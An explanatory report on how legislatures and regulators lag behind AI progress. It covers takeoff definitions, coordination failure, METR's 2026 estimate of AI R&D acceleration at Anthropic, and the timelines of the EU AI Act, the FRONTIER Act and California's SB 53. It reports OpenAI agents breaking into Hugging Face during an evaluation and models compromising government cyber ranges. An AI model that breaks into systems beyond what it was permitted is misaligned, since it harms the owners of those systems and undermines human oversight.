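# Mismatch between institutional decision cycles and the pace of AI progress

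## What is the argument that AI moves faster than institutions can decide?

Legislatures, regulators, courts, company boards and treaty bodies usually take years to notice a new problem, debate what to do and put a decision into effect. This period is the institution's decision cycle. AI systems now improve markedly within months, so several generations of them can come out during a single cycle. Writers on AI governance, the field concerned with how societies steer the development and use of AI, have worried about this mismatch for years. They worry most about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

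In plain premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI may pass from useful to dangerous within months.
2. The bodies that could restrain AI developers, or get them to act together, take years to decide.
3. Some of the possible harms are permanent, so a decision that comes too late cannot repair them.
4. Therefore, the faster the takeoff, the more of the outcome depends on whatever laws, agreements and habits already exist when it begins.

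The opening premise is a forecast, and people dispute it. The claim about institutions is easier to settle, since anyone can check it against the dates of laws, judgments and treaties. The argument depends more than it may seem on the claim about permanent harm. If people could undo every harm, delay would still be harmful, but a slow institution could repair the damage and write a better rule for next time. Human extinction, or a small group's lasting seizure of power, would leave nobody able to repair the damage. The conclusion is conditional, so someone who thinks a fast takeoff unlikely can still accept it.

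The argument also assumes, not always explicitly, that people would use extra time well. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave reasons to think they would. Early safety research is limited because nobody yet knows what form the dangerous systems will take, and a slower takeoff would let researchers work on the actual systems. They also expected concern to spread, and imagined public support as strong as that for work on climate change and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Competitors would have time to catch up with the leader, which would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now. These are informed guesses (no data support "hundreds of times"), but they explain why so many people in the field treat time as valuable in itself.

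### What "takeoff" means

The word has rival definitions, and they conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide readership, sorted takeoffs by the clock, using the time from human-level machine intelligence to something radically smarter. Which class a takeoff falls into affects which responses are feasible, as *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, points out. Bostrom's model of the process is a simple ratio:

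rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, because money and attention would pour in. He expected it to rise even faster after crossover, the point where the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

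Before crossover the feedback can be tiny. The reading group's example is a version of Google search that finds things 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. A product that did most of the staff's work would speed up the next improvement far more. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely on these grounds. The summary's writer was not convinced, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking.

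Cotton-Barratt and Ord also classified takeoffs by how long they take, but used different thresholds. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world economic output instead. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if output doubles within four years and that doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling begins.

| Definition | Fast | In between | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | minutes to days | months to years | decades to centuries |
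| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | days, weeks or months | no separate class | years or decades |
| Christiano | a one-year doubling of world output arrives with no completed four-year doubling before it | no separate class | a four-year doubling finishes first |

A takeoff of six months is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom and "fast" for Cotton-Barratt and Ord. For Christiano it could be fast or slow, depending on how the economy grew in the years before. From here on, a fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts many years or decades. A takeoff of a few years falls in between.

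Christiano's test is useful because economists could apply it, and AI Impacts has already applied it to historical data. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examined estimates of world output to see whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the arrival of farming. A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would therefore be the first such case in about five thousand years.

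But the test can mislead when applied to decision cycles. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. An economy could go from the first rate to the second within a few years and still count as having taken off "slowly". Output may also be a late signal, because AI could put some group beyond anyone's control before growth changes at all.

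Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the range of opinion has become narrow among people who expect any kind of AI takeoff. In the fast view, AI that has automated its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. In the slow view, the feedback loop has to wait until machines can also do the physical work behind AI, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. A legislature that takes several years to decide would struggle in either case. Cotra suspects that many people who are unworried expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science will speed research up modestly or merely keep it from slowing down, which would make the argument's first premise false.

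### Structural risk and coordination failure

The outcome depends on institutions as well as careful developers because some risks from AI arise from the incentives and arrangements among the actors. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) calls these structural risks and adds them to the two categories used in most discussion at the time: accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Those two categories focus on the last step before the harm and suggest a remedy aimed at one party, such as making an engineer more competent or denying a malicious user access. A structural risk would stay about the same if any one actor behaved better. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

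The argument's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn defensive fears into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

A more recent case shows that an apparent accident can have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better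 engineers might have helped, and so might a rule that applied to every company in the industry.

The structural problem that matters most here among developers of advanced AI is coordination failure, in which all parties end up worse off than if they had made an agreement and kept it. Suppose two companies are each about to train a much stronger model, and each would like both of them to spend six more months on testing. Each company ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). It gets 4 if it goes ahead while its rival waits, because it wins the market. It gets 3 if both wait, 2 if both go ahead, and 1 if it waits while its rival goes ahead. Going ahead is therefore better for each company whether its rival waits (4 against 3) or goes ahead (2 against 1). So both go ahead and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if they had agreed to wait and kept to it.

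Even if both companies mean well, each needs a way to check on the other and a penalty that makes cheating unattractive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that countries must share a definition of the problem, agree where to draw the lines, and have the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. Legislatures, regulators and treaty bodies exist to produce such arrangements, but they work slowly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted the work to start in calm times. Otherwise, once the danger was close, governments would have to agree on how to deliberate before they could discuss solutions.

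Some races are not coordination failures. If one company sees no danger and would lose from any joint delay, it and its rival want different things, so no pact would leave both better off. Only a body able to impose a rule could slow that company down.

### An older complaint

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the idea that institutions trail behind technology. His opening example was forestry. Americans cleared forests while they were plentiful and kept doing so long after the timber had begun to run out. By Ogburn's estimate, the country needed a conservation policy by about 1875 and began one only after 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. Some of the causes he listed are still familiar. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and a small group often needed a change that society as a whole had to make. Lags also occurred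 when a solution was already known. Germany had insurance for injured workers in 1884, and American states took decades to follow.

The concept was popular into the 1950s, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its history, although critics attacked it as subjective. The critics had a point, because measuring a lag requires deciding when the institution should have acted, and people who disagree about the policy will disagree about the date. Calling an AI law late raises the same problem.

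David Collingridge explained in 1980 why acting earlier is hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology to manage its risks. By the time they know enough, groups with an interest in keeping it as it is have grown up around it and obstruct control. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, gives the example of the internet, whose early enthusiasts did not foresee how governments and others would use it to restrict democratic freedoms. The think tank recommends that regulators and developers deal with each other early and often, testing rules as they go.

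The term "pacing problem", now common in legal scholarship, dates from around 2010. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", a line quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011). The slowness is partly deliberate. A 2008 post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that the legislative process is meant to curb passion and overreaction, which works well while the world changes gradually. Its example of strain was the sale of counterfeit goods on eBay, where American and French courts had reached opposite conclusions on nearly identical facts.

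The fullest treatment is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland describes rules that fit a technology as it was at one moment and are out of date by the time they apply, as happened with attempts to protect privacy. According to the publisher's description, oversight also became "bogged down and slower" while science sped up, which would make institutions partly responsible for the gap.

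### What takeoff adds

In most of these older cases, the institutions did eventually act. The United States adopted a forest policy and compensation for injured workers, though the delays did harm. Takeoff would change how far institutions fall behind and how likely they are to catch up.

The size of the mismatch could change within a single decision cycle. *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers technological growth 30 times as fast as today's. Economic growth would speed up by roughly the same factor if world output doubled in a year. At that rate, a century of inventions would arrive in a little over three years, and a law that took four years to pass would address a problem that was out of date by about 120 years of progress at today's pace. The factor of 30 is an illustration, and bottlenecks such as physical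 experiments and mining might keep the real one far lower. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there would be little time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

Institutions have usually caught up with new technologies through trial and error, which requires that they survive the errors. With an ordinary technology, governments often have years in which its effects are clear and they can still change its course, even if Collingridge was right that doing so gets steadily harder. A fast takeoff might shorten that period to weeks, after which no one might be able to restrain the developers or the systems themselves.

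Agreements that developers have already made seem to matter most when takeoff is fast, because there would be no time to negotiate new ones. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argues for acting early, because only a handful of companies lead the field now, which makes coordination easier than it would be later, and coordination would itself slow takeoff. But if a fast takeoff turned a six-month lead into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, as Cotra supposes it might, one developer could decide the outcome alone, and the others would have nothing left to bargain with. A gradual takeoff has risks too, because researchers may take each small step without reassessing the danger, as *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes. It is therefore unclear whether a fast takeoff makes coordination among developers and governments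 matter more or less.

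## How fast is AI progress in 2026?

The most detailed evidence on the current pace comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company's research was speeding up and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Below, "reference pace" means the rate of progress in that earlier period.

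### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

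METR's figure of two is a judgment based partly on a statistical estimate. Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR called its judgment highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

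According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at public models could argue that AI progress jumped once and its rate otherwise stayed the same, but Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A regulator who relied on public releases would therefore have noticed the acceleration later than Anthropic did.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that AI might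 soon be able to. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led over 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR's staff saw this material but did not fully agree on how to interpret it. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

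These are reasons for caution, but they don't suggest that METR was repeating Anthropic's claims. METR concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Still, while the 1.9 is a published estimate with an error range, forecasts of further acceleration depend heavily on the 80 percent, which is an informed guess.

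### What the index measures

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, is useful only for a while, because weak models fail nearly all of it and strong ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale by fitting a simple model to all the known scores:

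expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half of it right. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Progress at twice the rate therefore means twice as many points per year, but the index can't show whether one model is twice as capable as another.

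The index covers only what benchmarks test, which is mostly well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. It leaves out much of the work in which people disagree about what counts as a good result. METR is uncertain how its estimate relates to broader real-world ability.

On Epoch's public version, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training gained about 6 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days. Extending the trend from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which scored 137, gives about 167 for November 2026, so the record came roughly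 half a year early. Recent scores have a margin of error of about three points.

This is the second acceleration in three years. Epoch AI dates the first to April 2024, when the rate of improvement on its index rose by about 90 percent. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, that the two may have the same cause. The first happened mostly at OpenAI, which had begun training reasoning models, while Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost later. If so, its progress should continue at the new rate without accelerating again.

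Anthropic's late start on reasoning models can't explain a speed-up at OpenAI, which had already had its boost from them. OpenAI's best score rose from about 162 in April 2026 to about 174 in November, a rate of more than 20 points a year, though some of that could be noise.

### Two tests, before and after

The best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to 79 percent in eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every one of its interactive environments and the best AI models scored under 1 percent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 79 percent on the standard test setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain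 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the standard scores are the fairer comparison with March.

The other case concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat the institute's small and weakly defended network for the first time. The institute's December 1 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, found that both models compromised its hardest network without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never compromised that network.

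The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But the institute had also hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the gap between April and December is large even after allowing for the error.

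### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Once models solve a test, it can't measure their further improvement. METR reports that models are solving Anthropic's benchmarks within a year of launch, and new tests are harder to build than the old ones were. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's evidence on public models as of November 20.

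METR is best known for its chart of AI models' "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. That length had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The updated chart adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

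Longer tasks cause another problem, because someone has to establish how long they take a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore more reliable for a forecaster who wants the trend than for a regulator who needs to know whether a model has passed a particular level.

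### Will progress keep accelerating?

If METR is right that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, it must be helping researchers at Anthropic a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why the help has to be much larger than the doubling it produces. Capability grows through training compute and through better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Reasoning this way, Cotra estimates that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

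Researchers also need compute for their experiments. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, labor and experiment compute matter equally:

research progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the present labor multiple at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve. If AI's help keeps growing as models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

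The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has drawn a similar conclusion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is now about 1.7. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

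| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

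The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods overlap and rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic. The group's record is also mixed. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model gave an acceleration this large by November less than a 4 percent chance. Lifland and colleagues take the miss as a reason to expect faster progress, but it is also a reason to trust the model less, and they haven't worked out what went wrong.

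Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, separates two questions that these forecasts tend to combine: when AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he now expects automation much sooner but is only moderately more confident of an explosion afterward. Progress doubled without a compute shortage, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, as Lorica notes, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether a bottleneck is likely, the question on which the forecasts most depend.

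People also disagree about how much research depends on judgment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade and now expects it by 2030, largely because of mathematics, where AI recently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel grants that AI is still poor at devising new theories, but argues that AI research needs few of them. Companies want methods that measurably improve a model, and AI can try huge numbers of these. METR's failed evaluation designs are evidence against his argument, since someone has to decide what is worth measuring.

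The researcher Ege Erdil expects bottlenecks to delay AI progress for longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which may not be the same event that the 2027 date refers to. Two shorter-term estimates are easier to compare. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Even Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years after the debate.

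### Capabilities and effects

Changes in the world can be much slower than changes in test scores, and some researchers expect slow adoption to limit AI's effect on society for a long time. Even inside AI companies, benchmark trends can overstate the length of tasks that AI can handle. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these trends with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the trends implied tasks 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it could handle at Google. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted.

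How quickly an institution has to respond to AI progress depends on the problem. AI can't replace a company's accountants until the company has reorganized their work, so a labor ministry may have years to act. But AI agents can break into a company's network even if the company hasn't adopted AI, so an agency that protects computer networks has to keep up with what the models can do. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, as METR described in an investigation the following month.

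## How long do legislatures and regulators take?

The European Union's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and most of its obligations start later. In the United States, a major federal regulation often takes two and a half to four years, usually in addition to the time Congress took to pass the law that authorizes it. California, by contrast, passed a law on advanced AI within nine months of the bill's introduction.

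Figures for how long a law takes can cover different parts of the process. First a problem has to get onto the political agenda, and officials or legislators have to draft a bill. A committee examines and amends it, and the full legislature votes. Many laws then require an agency to write more specific rules. Companies get time to prepare before a compliance date, and regulators can enforce the law only after that date. A politician who says that a law took a year is usually counting only the time from introduction to the final vote.

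### Federal rules in the United States

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the histories of 16 significant rules chosen at random from four agencies. It did so because the agencies had little data on the time or staff that each rule needed. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Without the slowest rule, the average would be a little over three years. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies or all rules.

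The advocacy group Public Citizen later got a lower figure. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), the group found that an "economically significant" rule takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, or almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency. The average was over four years when an agency asked for comments before writing a proposal. That extra step may cause delay, or agencies may use it for rules that were going to be difficult anyway.

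Before issuing most rules, an agency has to publish a proposal, collect public comments and respond to them. It may also have to study how the rule would affect small businesses, get approval for new paperwork, and send the draft to a White House office that reviews costs and benefits. Many legal scholars believe that these requirements have piled up until agencies can barely act, a condition they call ossification.

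Two political scientists, Jason and Susan Yackee, tested this belief and mostly rejected it. Their *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data on every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies issued many rules and did so "relatively quickly". Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect might fade or reverse as a proposal got older. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) extended the work to the years from 1950 to 1990. A 1992 study of 150 environmental rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), had already found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

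The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* disputes this. It argues that the people to ask whether slow rulemaking is a problem are those who know what each agency is supposed to achieve, and that a great many of them consider it a serious one.

Both estimates can be right because they cover different rules and different periods. The Yackees included rules of every kind, many of them routine, and measured from the agency's proposal. Public Citizen included only rules with large economic effects and measured from an earlier point. A rule on advanced AI would be expensive, technically new and contested, so the two-and-a-half- to four-year figures are probably the better guide. The work before the proposal matters especially for AI, because that is when an agency has to find out what the technology can do.

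Agencies can skip the proposal stage in some circumstances, including emergencies. GAO checked a random sample of 1,338 final rules published from 2003 onward and estimated that agencies had skipped this stage for about 35 percent of major rules. The agencies often asked for comments anyway, but GAO found that they did not always respond and so missed a chance to improve the rules.

### The EU AI Act, date by date

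The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on an identical text. They have up to three readings, and the first has no time limit. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council then approve it at first reading. Laws passed at first reading during the 2014–2019 Parliament took about a year and a half on average, and the AI Act took twice as long.

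The Commission published a discussion paper in February 2020 and spent the next 14 months deciding what to propose. Its public consultation received more than 1,200 responses.

| Stage | Date | Full months since the proposal | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 21, 2021 | 0 | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| Council agrees its position | December 6, 2022 | 19 | ChatGPT is six days old |
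| Parliament agrees its position | June 14, 2023 | 25 | GPT-4 is three months old |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 9, 2023 | 31 | Google has just announced its first Gemini models |
| Council gives final approval | May 21, 2024 | 37 | OpenAI has just released GPT-4o |
| Act enters into force | August 1, 2024 | 39 | The first reasoning models are six weeks away |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2, 2025 | 45 | Several companies have reasoning models |
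| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2, 2025 | 51 | GPT-5 comes out five days later |
| Commission can enforce those duties with fines | August 2, 2026 | 63 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month before |
| Latest date the Commission proposed for listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 | 79 | |

The original proposal sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. This made sense for facial recognition, one of the technologies the Commission had in mind. But a chatbot has no single intended use, since the same model can write a poem, assess a loan application or look for flaws in software. The legislators therefore had to add a separate set of rules for general-purpose models while they were considering the bill.

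EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI to the AI Act in steps. The Council's position included general-purpose systems but left much of the detail for later. The Parliament then wrote specific duties for the developers of large models. The final deal set basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

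That threshold soon became a less complete measure of what a model could do, because it counts training operations and leaves out the computation that reasoning models perform while answering. However, the legislators had expected the threshold to become outdated and let the Commission change it without a new law. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission also needs time to prepare the change, but the whole procedure could take far less than 39 months.

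The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 20 points between the EU AI Act's entry into force and the start of its duties for general-purpose models, and by another 24 points by November 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and many of those models will be obsolete by then.

Europe has also been slow to build the institutions that the Act depends on. *The New York Times* called the law a cautionary tale in "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind", a report of September 27, 2026 based on more than 20 interviews. The Commission appointed the Act's 60-member scientific panel only in June 2026, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, a newsletter summary of the report (Parekh, 2026). By then the duties for general-purpose models had applied for ten months. The Commission's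 AI safety unit has about 40 people.

The high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, are the furthest behind. They were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. According to Parekh, the EU has since delayed some of the key rules. Under the December 2027 date, job applicants would get the Act's protection more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it.

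Some gaps come from how legislators designed the law. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation. Finishing the same text sooner would not have closed that gap.

### The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress

Congress follows a different pattern, drafting quickly and then stalling. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models, according to Parekh's summary of the *Times* report. The two released a draft on June 4 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among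 the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that it was a stand-alone bill taken from a broader package, the Great American AI Act.

The Obernolte-Franklin bill would require developers of the most advanced models to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The requirements would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went from first draft to formal bill in about three and a half months, which is fast for a technical subject on which the two parties have to compromise.

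The Hugging Face break-in then gave supporters a strong argument for acting. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that by late August one House member wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI models. On September 16, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan and nine other members from both parties asked House leaders for urgent action, calling the recent incidents "warning shots". In their letter, quoted in Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills. A day later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had come out of committee over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor.

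Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that neither party in Congress had agreed on a plan and that House leaders had little wish to hurry. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". In the Senate, the majority whip cited a tight schedule and other priorities, and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, so it lost support among some Democrats and safety advocates.

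Parekh writes that by late September the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee expected that a vote on AI legislation would probably have to wait until 2027. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed expires then. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, and the new committees would not be bound by any work already done on it.

Between April and December, while the bill waited, AI models went from first breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's small test network to breaking into its hardest one.

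Congress has been slow with less controversial measures too. The Commerce Department has had a center for testing AI models since the Biden administration, but in June 2026 the House Science Committee was still working on a bill to establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without such a law, an administration can change the center's role as it likes. The government has already renamed it twice (Kornbluh, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, 2026).

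### California's faster law

California took just under a year to introduce a law on catastrophic AI risks and bring it into force, while Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 53, on January 7, 2025. The legislature passed it in mid-September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers of advanced AI must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who are whistleblowers.

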